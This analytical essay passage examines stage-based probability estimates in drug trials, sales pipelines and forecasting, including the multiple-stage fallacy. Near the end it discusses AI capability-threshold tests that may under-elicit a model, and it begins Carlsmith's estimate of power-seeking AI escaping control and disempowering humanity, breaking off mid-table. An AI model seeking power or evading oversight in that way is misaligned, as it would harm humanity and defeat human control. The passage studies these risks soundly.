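DIA Global Forum's *Part 1*, an article on cancer drugs, also warns that multiplying path-by-path rates for single phases doesn't give the method's overall rate. Say 100 drugs start and 60 reach phase II. Of those 60, 20 are still in phase II and 20 have reached phase III, 10 of which have won approval. Multiplying the rates for finished transitions gives 60/100 × 20/40 × 10/20 = 15%. The path-by-path method leaves the 20 unfinished drugs out of the whole calculation and gives 10/80 = 12.5%. A company using these rates should also check which version of the tables it has, because a spreadsheet formatting error put wrong phase II and phase III figures in the original, as Wong, Siah and Lo (2018) explain in their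 *Corrigendum*.

The choice of unit matters almost as much. When Wong and colleagues counted only the lead indication, the main disease for which a company is developing a drug, the path-by-path rate rose from 13.8% to 21.6%. If a company tests one drug against five diseases and wins approval for one, its success rate is 100% counted by drug and 20% counted by programme. The first figure is more useful for valuing the company, and the second for deciding about the next trial.

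Schuhmacher and colleagues calculated success rates without dividing trials into phases. For each of 18 large companies, they divided the number of new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 2006 and 2022 by the number of active ingredients in trials over the same years. They reported an unweighted average of 14.3% across the companies, giving Novo Nordisk's 29 ingredients the same weight as Pfizer's 234. Pooling the companies gives 274/2,092, or 13.1%.

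This approach doesn't require a record of every phase, but it introduces two errors that cancel out only if a company's pipeline stays about the same size. An ingredient that entered phase I in 2021 counts in the total despite having almost no chance of approval by 2022, while a drug approved in 2007 counts as an approval even though it did most of its trials before the count began. The sample was also favourable, since Schuhmacher and colleagues included only companies that had survived the whole period with consistently successful research.

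The company rates in Schuhmacher and colleagues' study run from 8.1% for AbbVie to 22.8% for Amgen. The Amgen figure looks like a mistake, because the table lists 13 approvals from 95 ingredients, which is 13.7%. Schuhmacher and colleagues suggest that differences in strategy, such as appetite for risk and choice of disease, explain the spread. AbbVie, for instance, concentrated on winning further approvals for its arthritis drug Humira, which are left out of the count. But luck would explain the spread just as well. A chi-squared test, which compares the scatter in a set of counts with what chance would produce, gives 14.5, where 17 would be typical if all the companies had the same prospects. Using the published rate for Amgen raises the result only to about 19. One company's rate, even over seventeen years, therefore gives an investor little evidence about its prospects.

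| Estimate | Period | What counts as one case | Likelihood of approval from phase I |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIO | 2006–2015 | Drug and disease | 9.6% |
| BIO | 2011–2020 | Drug and disease | 7.9% |
| Chancellor | 2014–2023 | Drug and disease | 6.7% |
| Wong and colleagues, phase by phase | 2000–2015 | Drug and disease | 6.9% |
| Wong and colleagues, path by path | 2000–2015 | Drug and disease | 13.8% |
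| Wong and colleagues, path by path | 2000–2015 | Drug and its lead disease | 21.6% |
| Schuhmacher and colleagues, pooled | 2006–2022 | Active ingredient, 18 large companies | 13.1% |

BIO's first figure and the path-by-path estimate cover different years, but this explains little of the gap between them. When Wong and colleagues reran their calculation using only data from 2006–2015, their rate fell by 0.6 percentage points.

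### Rates that go out of date

The first three rows of the table use the same database and method, so differences in either can't explain the fall from 9.6% to 6.7%. An influential 2014 article put the figure at 10.4%, which is the source of the common rule that one drug in ten succeeds. Someone who applied the 2014 rate to 1,000 new programmes would expect 104 approvals, compared with 67 at the latest rate.

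Chancellor thinks companies have become stricter early on. Over 75% of programmes passed phase I in 2006–2008, but fewer than 40% did in 2021–2023. Phase I used to be mainly a safety check in healthy volunteers, but companies now often enrol patients and look for early signs that the drug works, so they can drop a weak drug before paying for a large trial. David Thomas, a co-author of the 2011–2020 report, gave a different reason when BIO presented the report, saying that more small firms had entered the data and were willing to disclose early failures.

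If Thomas is right, part of the decline only reflects better reporting, and drugs were never as likely to succeed as people thought. The stricter phase I selection that Chancellor proposes as an explanation should leave better drugs for the later phases, but success rates in phases II and III fell too. Chancellor notes that companies may have already developed the easiest drugs, and that new ones have to compete with more existing treatments. The data don't show how much each cause contributed.

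The decline also looks less dramatic over a longer period. *Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026) collects 60 estimates from 25 studies going back to 1963. The average success rate was about 10% in the 1960s, 20% in the 1980s and 9% in the 2010s. The early studies were mostly company surveys, often with fewer than 100 drugs, and the later ones used commercial databases, so some of the rise and fall may come from the change in sources.

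In April 2025, the IQVIA Institute's *Stabilization and improvement seen in multiple key biopharma R&D metrics* reported a higher success rate in phase III. A year later, a blog post by Roland (2026) on the institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* described industry-wide success rates as unchanged, except at a group of small companies that had used AI to find or design their drugs. Over the latest three years, 75% of these companies' programmes passed phase I, well above the rate at similar companies without AI.

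The 75% is hard to interpret because passing phase I means that a company chose to continue, so a high rate can come from good drugs or from lenient managers. Roland points out that lenient managers would have sent more weak drugs into phase II, and the AI group did no worse there than its peers. That is some evidence for better drugs, but the group was small, and too few of its drugs had finished phase III to draw any conclusions about approval.

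### How much a rate says about one drug

The likelihood of approval varies considerably by disease area. In BIO's report on 2011–2020, the likelihood of approval from phase I was 23.9% in haematology (blood disorders) and 3.6% in urology. In Chancellor's later figures, haematology was still the highest, at 19.1%, and respiratory disease the lowest, at 4.5%.

These rates can change a lot between editions. In BIO's 2006–2015 report, respiratory drugs had a 12.8% likelihood of approval, above the average for all diseases, and urology drugs had 11.4%. The urology figure was based on only 108 exits across all phases. Judged by the next report, a urology company that relied on it would have overestimated its chances threefold.

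BIO's counts can also show how much these rates would help a forecaster. If BIO's 2006–2015 rates held exactly for new programmes, in the same mix of phases and diseases, a forecaster who gave every programme the overall chance of approval, about 26%, would have a Brier score of 0.191. Using a separate rate for each phase would lower the score to 0.132, a reduction of nearly a third.

Knowing a drug's disease area improves predictions only slightly. Among phase I programmes, a single rate for all of them scores 0.0905, and a separate rate for each disease area scores 0.0876, which is 3% better (lower is better). Cancer drugs make up a third of these programmes, and their success rate is only about five percentage points below the average. Haematology's rate is far above average, but it contributes few programmes, and about three quarters of its new drugs still fail. The fivefold difference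 in success rates between disease areas matters a lot to a company that plans to fund fifty programmes, but it won't help much in predicting which of two cancer drugs will succeed.

Narrower groups can better distinguish drugs by their chance of approval, if people agree on how to define the groups. Wong and colleagues compared programmes that used a biomarker, such as a genetic mutation, to select patients with programmes that did not. Calculated phase by phase, the likelihood of approval was 10.3% with a biomarker and 5.5% without, and in cancer it was 10.7% and 1.6%. When they also included trials that were only evaluating a new biomarker, they found no significant difference. For rare diseases, they estimated a likelihood of 6.2%, while BIO had reported 25.3%. BIO had left out rare cancers, and when Wong and colleagues did the same, their estimate rose to 13.6%. Estimates for rare disease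 drugs can therefore differ fourfold depending on who defines the group and how they count.

### Replacing the flat rate

One alternative is to use many features of a drug at once. In 2019, Lo, Siah and Wong trained machine-learning models on several thousand drug-disease pairs, with over 140 features describing the drugs and their trials. When comparing a drug that won approval with one that did not, the models scored the approved drug higher 78% of the time for drugs that had been through phase II, and 81% of the time for those that had been through phase III. Random guessing would be right half the time.

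That improves on a flat rate, which gives every drug in a phase the same score. The most useful features included trial results, how fast the trials recruited patients, whether the drug already had approval for another disease, and the sponsor's track record. But trial results are available only after the company has paid for the trial, so the models are more useful for deciding whether to continue after a trial than whether to run it. Even a model that ranks drugs well may also give poorly calibrated probabilities.

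Statisticians take a different approach when they have a particular trial in mind. A trial's power is the probability that it succeeds if the drug has the effect its designers hope for. People sometimes use this as the drug's probability of success, which forgets that the drug may not work so well. Assurance, which Anthony O'Hagan and colleagues set out in 2005, averages over the possible effects instead:

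assurance = sum of P(effect) × P(trial succeeds | effect)

A hypothetical phase III trial has 90% power if the drug works as well as hoped. There is a 50% chance that it does, a 30% chance that it works half as well, and a 20% chance that it does nothing. With half the effect, the trial would succeed about 37% of the time. With no effect, it would still succeed 2.5% of the time by luck. The assurance, or overall chance of success, is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.37 + 0.2 × 0.025 ≈ 0.57, well below the 90% power.

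The calculation depends on the three chances in the first step, which someone has to supply from earlier trials or expert opinion. Those chances also depend on the gates the drug has already passed. *A modelling framework for improved design and decision-making in drug development* makes this point about simulations that calculate the probability of success instead of taking it as an input. Their inputs are the drug's assumed true effect, the variation between patients, the size of the trial and the result that would count as success. Earlier decisions affect the probability by changing which drugs are left.

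Suppose the company in the example first runs a phase II trial that passes 80% of drugs with the full effect, 40% of those with half the effect and 10% of those with none. Among the drugs that pass, the chances of a full effect, half effect and no effect become 74%, 22% and 4%, and the assurance of the same phase III trial rises from 57% to 75%. If the company relaxed its phase II gate, its phase III probability would fall, even with the same phase III trial and the same drugs entering phase II. A stage probability from a company with strict gates may therefore be wrong for a company with loose ones.

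The Novartis method that Hampson and colleagues describe belongs to this family. It starts from industry success rates, updates them with the company's own phase II results, and adds expert opinion or outside data where needed. It also allows for differences between the phase II trials and the planned phase III trials, such as a different measure of benefit. This is more informative than a flat 55%, but Hampson and colleagues illustrate the method with an example, which can't show whether its probabilities match outcomes.

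Testing a company's stage probabilities would take a long time. If a company gives every drug entering phase III a 60% chance and the true rate is 50%, it needs roughly 100 finished programmes to distinguish the gap from chance. Schuhmacher and colleagues counted only 129 active ingredients that AstraZeneca had in trials at any phase between 2006 and 2022. Companies could find out sooner by pooling their old forecasts, though they probably regard these as secret.

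### Do gates improve decisions?

AstraZeneca is the best-known example of a company that made its criteria for advancing drugs stricter. In 2011 it began to judge projects by whether they had the right biological target, tissue, safety, patients and commercial potential. In 2018 the company's scientists reported that the share of candidate drugs that went from nomination, which comes before human trials, to the end of phase III had risen from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016. Filipova and colleagues list a later success rate from phase I of 21.7% for the company, based on 102 candidates. Most of the other datasets they found for the 2000s and 2010s have rates between 5% and 13%.

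The improvement is large, but a before-and-after comparison can't show how much of it came from the new framework. AstraZeneca started from an unusually bad period, so its results would probably have improved somewhat anyway. It also changed which drugs it worked on. Roland, Fox and Baker's *Enhancing the Efficiency of Pharmaceutical R&D* quotes Mene Pangalos, who led much of the company's research, as saying that it had cut its pipeline significantly to concentrate on quality. Drugs also take about ten years to go through trials, so many that finished phase III by 2016 must have started before the reform. Over 2006–2022, 17 of AstraZeneca's 129 ingredients won approval, or 13.2%, which is almost exactly the average for large companies.

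Pfizer's success rate in phase II also rose, from 19% to 53%, after it began using biomarkers to judge drugs early, according to *Challenges and potential of using digital biomarkers in healthcare and clinical trials*. The same doubts apply, though large gains at two companies are more persuasive than at one.

A higher success rate isn't always an improvement. Roland and colleagues, who are consultants at the data company IQVIA, work out the costs for an imaginary drug company under three sets of rates:

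| | Phase I | Phase II | Phase III | Overall | Cost per approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 45% | 38% | 65% | 11% | $2.8 billion |
| Stricter phase I | 34% | 50% | 70% | 12% | $2.5 billion |
| Looser phases I and II | 60% | 40% | 50% | 12% | $2.9 billion |

Both changes raise the overall rate to 12%, but only the stricter company saves money. For each approval, it runs 1.4 programmes in phase III, where trials cost most, while the looser company runs two. Neither the overall rate nor the phase I rate shows that the stricter company is better, because the overall rates are equal and the looser company's phase I rate is higher.

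Roland and colleagues also describe how a company can drift into the looser pattern. Research departments often have targets for the number of drugs they advance, and managers who want to fill a gap in the pipeline may lower their standards. Success rates in phases I and II rise immediately, and the failures appear in phase III some years later. This account is based on consulting experience and a model, so it is better evidence that the problem can occur than of how common it is.

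Guedj and Scharfstein found some direct evidence in 2004 by comparing 235 cancer drugs at large, established companies and at small ones that had never brought a drug to market. The small companies were more likely to move a drug from phase I to phase II, but their phase II results were much less promising, and their drugs were less likely to reach phase III or win approval. A manager whose company has only one drug has a reason not to stop it. Having worse drugs would not by itself explain why small companies advanced more of them out of phase I. The gap was also wider for small companies with plenty of cash, which fits the idea that managers keep going while they can afford to.

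Managers also stop drugs that might have worked. In the studies Filipova and colleagues collected, an average of 23.5% of failures had commercial, strategic or other non-biological reasons, and the rest came mainly from poor efficacy or safety. Several of these researchers work for organisations that promote alternatives to animal testing, and a high share of biological failures supports their case. The 23.5% also includes failures with no stated reason, so the true commercial share could be higher or lower.

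Even a rough share changes what the rates mean. If 91 of 100 drugs fail and 23.5% of those failures are not biological, companies stopped about 21 drugs for reasons unrelated to whether they worked. Without those 21, the success rate is 9 of 79, or 11% instead of 9%. This assumes the abandoned drugs were about as good as the others, which may be generous, since companies probably give up more easily on drugs with mediocre results. Chancellor expects more such decisions in cancer, where many companies pursue similar drugs and only the most distinctive are likely to sell. Transition rates for cancer drugs therefore depend partly on how many competitors the drugs have, and can fall even when the drugs are just as likely to help patients.

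## How well do stage probabilities predict sales?

Drug developers can look up how often earlier drugs passed each phase. Sales teams usually have less to go on, but they use stage probabilities all the time. They multiply the value of each open deal by the probability for its stage, then add up the results to forecast revenue. This total is the weighted pipeline:

weighted pipeline = sum of (deal value × stage probability)

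The deals in this table are invented, but the percentages are the software company HubSpot's defaults, according to its *Set up and manage object pipelines*.

| Stage | Default probability | Value of open deals | Weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment scheduled | 20% | $500,000 | $100,000 |
| Qualified to buy | 40% | $300,000 | $120,000 |
| Presentation scheduled | 60% | $200,000 | $120,000 |
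| Decision maker bought-in | 80% | $100,000 | $80,000 |
| Contract sent | 90% | $100,000 | $90,000 |
| Total | | $1,200,000 | $510,000 |

### Where the percentages come from

HubSpot doesn't say where its default percentages come from. Customers can change them, but they all start with the same ones whatever they sell, so the defaults can't reflect a customer's own sales record. The probabilities in Oracle's suggested stages for financial firms look even less like they're based on data, because each is the stage's position in the list times 10%. The third stage gets 30% and the seventh gets 70%.

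Defaults also differ between products. Method's *Create edit an opportunity stage* gives 10% to deals in "Qualification", and Salesforce's *Create and manage stages and sales processes* uses the same figure as an example. HubSpot gives 40% to deals that are "Qualified to buy". The labels may not mean quite the same thing, but software defaults could lead one firm to count a $100,000 deal as $10,000 and another to count the same deal as $40,000.

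A firm can replace the default probabilities with its own win rates. A hundred past deals in a stage are enough to estimate that stage's win rate to within about ten percentage points, as long as the firm recorded the stages properly.

### Why the method needs many deals

How far a correct forecast can miss depends on the number of deals. Suppose one team has forty deals of $50,000, each with a 20% chance, and another has a single $2 million deal with a 20% chance. Both have an expected revenue of $400,000. For n independent deals of value v and win probability p, the standard deviation, which measures how far the total typically falls from its average, is

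v × √(n × p × (1 − p))

The standard deviation is about $126,000 for the first team and $800,000 for the second. The first team will bring in between $200,000 and $600,000 about 93% of the time. The second will bring in nothing four times out of five and $2 million the rest of the time.

Bohanec, Robnik-Šikonja and Kljajić Borštnar (2017), in *Organizational Learning Supported by Machine Learning Models Coupled with General Explanation Methods*, point out that firms with few deals most need a good forecast, because they could win all of their deals or none.

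Having forty deals helps less if they tend to succeed or fail together, as they might when a recession makes customers cut their budgets. A correlation of just 0.1 between each pair of deals would raise the first team's standard deviation to $280,000. Having more deals also doesn't correct a wrong stage probability. If the true win rate is 10%, the first team will average $200,000 and reach its $400,000 forecast about one time in 24.

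### Sellers against statistical models

Published tests of stage percentages are hard to find. Most independent studies instead compare sellers' own estimates with statistical models, some of which include the stage among their many inputs.

Yan, Zhang and colleagues made the largest comparison, in *On Machine Learning towards Predictive Sales Pipeline Analytics*, at a multinational technology company in 2013. They took between 100,000 and 200,000 sales leads from each of four business lines and tried to predict which ones the company would win in the next two weeks. In pairs of one lead that the company won and one that it didn't, the sellers had rated the won lead higher 59% to 67% of the time, depending on the business line, compared with 50% for guessing. A standard statistical model did so 66% to 71% of the time, and the researchers' best model 70% to 74%. The sellers may have been rating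 the chance of ever winning the deal, in which case a two-week test was a bit unfair to them.

Sellers did worst in new markets, where the sales teams were less experienced. They improved in the following quarter, when they could see the model's scores, and some said they checked the scores before entering their own ratings.

Yan, Gong and colleagues (2015), in *Sales pipeline win propensity prediction*, tested a simpler model on service contracts in eight regions. In the first quarter of 2014, the model ranked deals better than the sellers did in six regions, but the sellers were clearly better in North America and slightly better in Central and Eastern Europe.

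Rezazadeh (2020), in *A Generalized Flow for B2B Sales Predictive Modeling*, used 25,578 closed deals from a global consulting firm that required sellers to enter a probability of winning for each one. On the 30% of deals set aside for testing, the sellers' predictions were right 67% of the time and those of the paper's model 85%. The model's figure is probably too high, because its inputs included the past win rate of each client and salesperson, which Rezazadeh seems to have calculated before setting the test deals aside. The win rate for a client with only one deal would then be the outcome of that deal.

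A three-month trial on 846 new deals avoided that problem, and the model still scored 83% against the sellers' 63%. The sellers were mainly too pessimistic, predicting a win for only 59% of the deals the firm won. But Rezazadeh used twelve cut-offs, chosen by business segment and deal size, to turn the model's probabilities into predictions, and describes no such tuning for the sellers. If the sellers ranked deals well, a lower cut-off would have fixed many of their errors.

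The result also changes when deals are weighted by contract value. The sellers were then right 77% of the time and the model 75%. The change means that the sellers judged large deals better than small ones, while the model was better on small deals.

Bohanec and colleagues studied 448 past deals at a single company. The standard fields in its customer database predicted very little, so they added others, such as whether the contact had authority over the budget. Each month from March 2016 to June 2017, the sellers forecast which deals would close that month. A consultant then made a separate forecast with the help of the researchers' model, and the sellers could revise theirs after seeing it. In March 2017, the sellers' first forecasts were 17% accurate, the consultant's 43% and the revised ones 65%.

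The forecasts that sellers revised after seeing the model's were the most accurate in most months, so the sellers apparently knew things that were not in the model. But no comparison group of sellers revised their forecasts without seeing the model's, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking again.

Newer papers report higher accuracy, but on different questions. Wang, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *B2B Customer Conversion Prediction*, predicted with 91% accuracy whether a business customer would show interest in buying, which happens before a deal enters the pipeline. *SalesRLAgent* (2025) claims 96.7% accuracy for a tool that predicts sales from conversations. Neither figure means much without the base rate. In one business line that Yan and colleagues studied, always predicting failure would have been 87.5% accurate.

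### What a stage records

Stage percentages can be inaccurate because many stages record what the seller has done rather than what the buyer has decided. An article on the business site CustomerThink imagines three companies bidding for the same $1 million contract. Each has submitted a proposal, and each company's software gives submitted proposals a 75% chance of winning. Together they forecast $2.25 million from a contract that only one of them can win. One company might win 75% of its bids, but all three can't if they keep bidding against one another. The writer has found that sales managers who use 75% at this stage tend to report actual win rates of 40% to 60%.

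A reader who uses similar percentages with clients replied that they work if the stages have the right criteria, such as the buyer's commitment to do business. HubSpot also recommends stages based on buyer actions that someone can check, but its own defaults don't always follow this advice. For example, a seller can move a deal to "Contract sent", at 90%, without any sign that the buyer intends to sign.

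Better criteria would help only if sellers recorded each stage when the deal reached it. Pramanik, Graff and Decaro (2025), in *On factors influencing consumer preference in pipeline stages*, studied a medical-terminology company with an eight-stage pipeline. Of 174 customers with a single deal that had moved past the start, only 24 had stage changes on more than one day. Pramanik and colleagues suggest that staff may have updated several stages at once, or only after the customer had decided. If staff enter a deal's stages after winning it, the later stages will show high win rates that don't apply to open deals. Rezazadeh's data may have a similar problem, since one salesperson had 1,908 wins and no losses.

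### Deals that slip or go stale

HubSpot assigns its default percentages by stage, regardless of how long a deal has been there, so a deal that has waited a year for its presentation gets the same 60% as one from last week. A percentage for eventual success can also mislead a firm forecasting this quarter's revenue. If 60% of deals in a stage eventually close, but only half of those close this quarter, the right figure for the quarter is 30%. Bohanec and colleagues found that many deals slipped to a later month throughout their study, and their model could not predict which ones.

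The best model that Yan and colleagues tested takes time into account. Each deal has a base rate of winning that depends on features such as its size, product and stage. The rate goes up whenever the seller opens or updates the deal's record, and the effect then fades:

rate of winning = base rate + sum over past actions of a × w × e^(−w × time since the action)

Here a is the total effect of an action and w is how quickly it fades. If w is 0.5 per week, 61% of the effect remains after one week and about 1% after nine weeks, so a neglected deal gradually returns to its base rate. Sellers may return to a record when the customer is about to sign, so this doesn't mean that opening the record helps win the deal.

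*Forecasting Sales Delay through Time-aware Analysis of Sales Events in Textual Reports* (Tsunokake, Homma and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Japanese company Hitachi, gives mixed evidence on whether a deal's stage helps predict when the order will arrive. The researchers predicted order dates using written reports from a Japanese company's sellers. That company's scheduled dates were wrong by 96 days on average. The researchers' method, which combined the deal's current stage with the seller's written expectations and other clues, was wrong by 71 days.

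When Tsunokake and colleagues left out sellers' expected closing dates, the error rose to 115 days, which is worse than relying on the original schedule. Leaving out a deal's current stage raised the error by 28 days, but leaving out the time spent in that stage made almost no difference. All of these deals ended in an order, so the study can't show whether old deals are more likely to fail. The estimated effects also look unstable.

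### Reasons to misreport a stage

Sellers have a stake in how they rate their own leads, just as an AI company has a stake in the results when it tests its own model. Yan and colleagues observed sellers giving some leads low ratings so that coworkers with access to the same clients wouldn't compete for them. Others gave high ratings because their managers judged them on measures of progress as well as final revenue. Yan and colleagues say that many sellers did this, but they don't give a number. Rezazadeh makes the same claim, citing their work.

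Investors and consultants describe similar behaviour. *Control, or Be Controlled* (2016), from the venture capital firm a16z, describes a type of seller called a "sandbagger", who won't commit to any deal until the end of the quarter, perhaps to avoid accountability or to look like a hero at the last minute. Forrester's *Applying Science to the Sales Forecast* warns that managers often adjust the figures under pressure from above, which can add further errors.

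With HubSpot's defaults, a seller who moves a $100,000 deal from "Qualified to buy" to "Decision maker bought-in" adds $40,000 to the forecast, even if nothing has changed for the buyer. Using real win rates doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose a firm wins 50 of every 100 deals that belong in the proposal stage, but sellers move another 50 deals there too early, and 5 of those are won. The stage's win rate falls to 55 out of 150, or 37%. The total forecast stays accurate as long as sellers keep moving deals early at the same rate. If a new manager stops them, the firm will forecast 37 wins from 100 proposals and get 50.

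### A crude rule or a seller's judgement

Fixed stage percentages are crude, but they may still beat unaided judgement if people apply them consistently. Yan and colleagues note that some sales teams overrate their leads and others underrate them, which makes their ratings hard to compare. A fixed percentage treats every team's deals alike, and the firm can lower it if it proves too high.

The studies partly support this argument, because statistical models usually predicted sales better than sellers did. But those models learned from past outcomes and used far more information than the stage. *A Bayesian classification approach to improving performance* (2015) comes closest to testing a fixed rule. An existing score with fixed weights predicted 75.6% of outcomes correctly, while a model trained on past sales got 90.6% on the same deals. The fixed score did reasonably well, but the comparison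 didn't include sellers' judgement.

Rezazadeh's three-month trial allows a rough comparison between sellers' predictions and a rule that always predicts a win. The published figures imply that the firm won nearly 70% of the deals, so the rule would have been right more often than the sellers, whose accuracy was 63%. But the rule would have done badly on the large deals that matter most to revenue. The firm won only about 49% of the total contract value, so the rule's accuracy weighted by value would have been about 49%, compared with the sellers' 77%. Stage percentages might do better than this rule, but Rezazadeh did not test them.

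The only direct comparison of stage probabilities with judgement is anecdotal. Tunguz, in *Longitudinal sales analysis*, writes that adding up sales managers' estimates tends to be more accurate than a top-down calculation from the pipeline. Managers may take the stage into account in their estimates, so the two methods aren't fully separate.

Firms can combine statistics with human forecasts. *A Bayesian Model for Sales Forecasting at Sun Microsystems* describes how the computer company did this because its products changed too quickly for statistics alone. The revised forecasts in Bohanec and colleagues' study also combined the two. A firm with hundreds of similar deals can sensibly start with its own win rates by stage, and sellers' knowledge is most worth adding for the few largest deals.

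## Do discrete stages hide uncertainty?

Sorting deals, drugs or AI models into stages can lose information in four ways. An average hides differences between cases. Even a sales team that has calculated its own win rates has only one number for all the deals in a stage. A noisy test can put cases near the line in the wrong stage. People may also multiply rates that shouldn't be combined, or treat the order of the stages as a measurement. How much this matters depends on what someone uses the stages for.

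### Different cases under one average

Suppose a stage holds 100 projects. Half have a 10% chance of success and half have a 70% chance, but the firm gives them all 40%. About 40 will succeed, so the forecast is calibrated. Its Brier score (lower is better) is 0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.24. A forecaster who could tell the two groups apart and gave them 10% and 70% would score (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3) / 2 = 0.15.

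The difference can be worth a lot of money. Say each project costs $30 million to continue and pays $100 million if it succeeds. At a 40% chance of success, each one looks worth $10 million, so the firm continues all 100 and expects to earn $1 billion. If it knew which 50 were weak, it would drop them, avoiding an average loss of $20 million each, and expect to earn $2 billion. But if continuing cost only $5 million, even the weak projects would be worth keeping, so the firm would make the same choice with either forecast.

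These gains are possible only if someone can tell the cases apart in advance. In the BIO data on drugs, using a separate rate for each disease area improved the score for phase I programmes by only 3%. A flat rate may be close to the best forecast anyone can make early in a project.

The average also changes with the mix of cases, for example when a drug company relaxes an earlier gate. Capability levels with no upper limit, such as OpenAI's Critical, have a similar problem because they cover both models that barely qualify and models far beyond the threshold. A probability of harm estimated from the first few models to reach such a level would probably become too low as models improve.

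### Cases near the cut-off

In a hypothetical test, a model crosses a capability threshold if its true ability is 50 points or more. The test's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points.

| True ability | Chance of scoring 50 or more |
|---|---|
| 40 | 2% |
| 48 | 34% |
| 52 | 66% |
| 60 | 98% |

A model with a true ability of 52 is over the threshold, but the test misses it a third of the time. Averaging four tests would halve the error and reduce the chance of a miss to 21% if the errors are independent. If the evaluators don't know how to get the model to do its best, all four scores will be too low, and repeating the test won't correct this.

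The company could also act before a model reaches the threshold. To catch 95% of models whose true ability is exactly 50, it would have to treat any score above about 42 as a warning. But a model with a true ability of 45, which is under the threshold, would then trigger the warning 74% of the time. Anthropic gave up on a fixed safety buffer partly because nobody could say with confidence how big it should be. In this example, the right size depends on the test's error and on how many false alarms the company will accept.

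Mistakes in both directions also make stages look more alike than they are. Suppose equal numbers of deals belong in an early stage and a late stage, the early ones succeed 20% of the time and the late ones 60%, and sellers file a fifth of each group under the wrong stage. The recorded success rates are then 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 60% = 28% for the early stage and 52% for the late one. Collecting more data of the same quality won't correct this.

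Medical researchers have studied the effects of splitting a continuous measurement, such as the level of a tumour marker in the blood, into "high" and "low". The statisticians Royston, Altman and Sauerbrei argued against the practice in 2006. *Reporting methods in studies developing prognostic models in cancer*, a review of published models, likens the loss from splitting a variable in two to discarding a third of the data.

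That figure is easy to derive for a measurement that follows a bell curve and has a straight-line relationship with the outcome. If researchers split the measurement at its median, the two groups keep 2/π, or about 64%, of its power to explain the outcome. A measurement that explained 25% of the variation in outcomes between patients would explain only 16% after the split. Four equal groups would keep 86%, so adding levels recovers much of what a single cut-off loses.

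According to the review, splitting also creates unrealistic steps in predicted risk. Suppose patients' risk rises evenly from 10% to 50% across the range of a test. Cutting the range in half gives one group an average risk of 20% and the other 40%. Patients just below and just above the cutoff both have a risk of about 30%, but their predictions differ by 20 percentage points.

Researchers can make things worse by choosing the cut-off after looking at the results. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)* warns particularly against picking the cut-off with the smallest P value, which measures how surprising a result would be if only chance were at work. Each extra cut-off researchers try gives them another chance to find an impressive result by luck. Splitting a measurement into categories can also make one factor's effect appear to depend on another when it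 doesn't, according to *Spurious interaction as a result of categorization*.

### Rates that don't multiply

Suppose that half of a firm's projects are strong and pass each of two hurdles with probability 0.8, while the other half are weak and pass each with probability 0.2. If the firm tried every project at both hurdles, it would find a 50% pass rate at each. Multiplying the two rates gives 25%, but the true chance of passing both is (0.8² + 0.2²) / 2 = 34%.

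Following 1,000 projects through both hurdles accounts for the missing ones. The first hurdle is passed by 500 projects, 400 strong and 100 weak. Of those, 320 strong and 20 weak projects pass the second, which is 340 out of 500, or 68%. If the firm uses this second rate, it gets the right product, 0.5 × 0.68 = 0.34.

The error grows with the number of hurdles. With six, multiplying the 50% pass rates together gives a 1.6% chance of passing them all, while the true chance is 13%. The pass rate among the remaining projects rises from 50% at the first hurdle to 68%, 76%, 79%, 80% and 80% at the next five, because nearly all the weak projects have gone by the later hurdles.

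Multiplying stage probabilities can also overestimate the chance of success if what helps at one stage hurts at another. A high dose may make a drug more likely both to work and to cause side effects. If half the drugs have a 0.8 chance of working and a 0.2 chance of being safe, and the other half have the reverse, 16% pass both tests, but multiplying the average chances gives 25%.

Companies can mostly avoid these errors by counting only the projects that reached each gate. Someone forecasting a one-off event has no past cases to count, so they have to imagine what they would believe if all the earlier steps had happened.

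### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for US president, which Trump went on to win. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to get through, from a "free-for-all" to an "endgame" at the party's convention, and gave him at most a 50% chance at each. Multiplying six 50% chances gives about 1.6%.

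Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses this forecast to illustrate what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. People list stages, give each a moderate probability, multiply, and end up with a small number, which they could do for almost anything, including things that happen. *Multiple stage fallacy*, a reference page on the idea, attributes the error to three habits:

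- People don't update enough when they merely imagine that the earlier stages have succeeded.
- They overlook other routes to the outcome. Trump won enough delegates that the convention fight in Silver's sixth stage never took place.
- They avoid probabilities near 0% or 100%, so adding stages keeps pushing the answer down.

A single win for Trump is weak evidence against a 2% forecast, because unlikely things sometimes happen. According to the page, a low number may have been reasonable in 2015. Its stronger evidence is from late March 2016, when Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's method would then have given him at most a 25% chance, but prediction markets put it at 75%. In the example with strong and weak projects, a project that has passed four hurdles has a 64% chance of passing the last two, because it is almost certainly strong. Scientific American's *Are Statistics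 Still Useful in Politics?* also criticises Silver for treating the stages as independent, and calls his choice of six arbitrary.

Yudkowsky concludes that people shouldn't use the method at all. Kaufman (2016) disagrees in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, responding to Yudkowsky's criticism of his staged estimate of whether cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman replies that he made each probability conditional on the earlier steps and could see only one plausible route to revival. He concedes that it is hard to fully imagine how one's beliefs would change along the way. The first version of his estimate also had so many "other" categories that unspecified problems alone gave a 75% chance of failure.

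Kaufman's best counterexample is the conversion funnel, which businesses use to estimate how many people will continue through each step to a purchase. He says these estimates do pretty well, and much better than guessing the overall rate. But a business can often count the customers who reached each step, so its rates are already conditional, whereas someone estimating the chance of a successful revival has never seen anybody reach even the middle of the sequence. The funnel shows that the arithmetic works with good inputs, but leaves open whether people can guess those inputs well.

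### Carlsmith's six premises

People have had the same dispute for years about a well-known estimate of AI risk. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written for Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, Carlsmith (2021) estimated the chance that by 2070 AI systems would seek power, escape human control and permanently disempower humanity. He split the argument into six premises, each conditional on the ones before.

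| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand power | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than ones that look attractive but would seek power | 40% | 21% |
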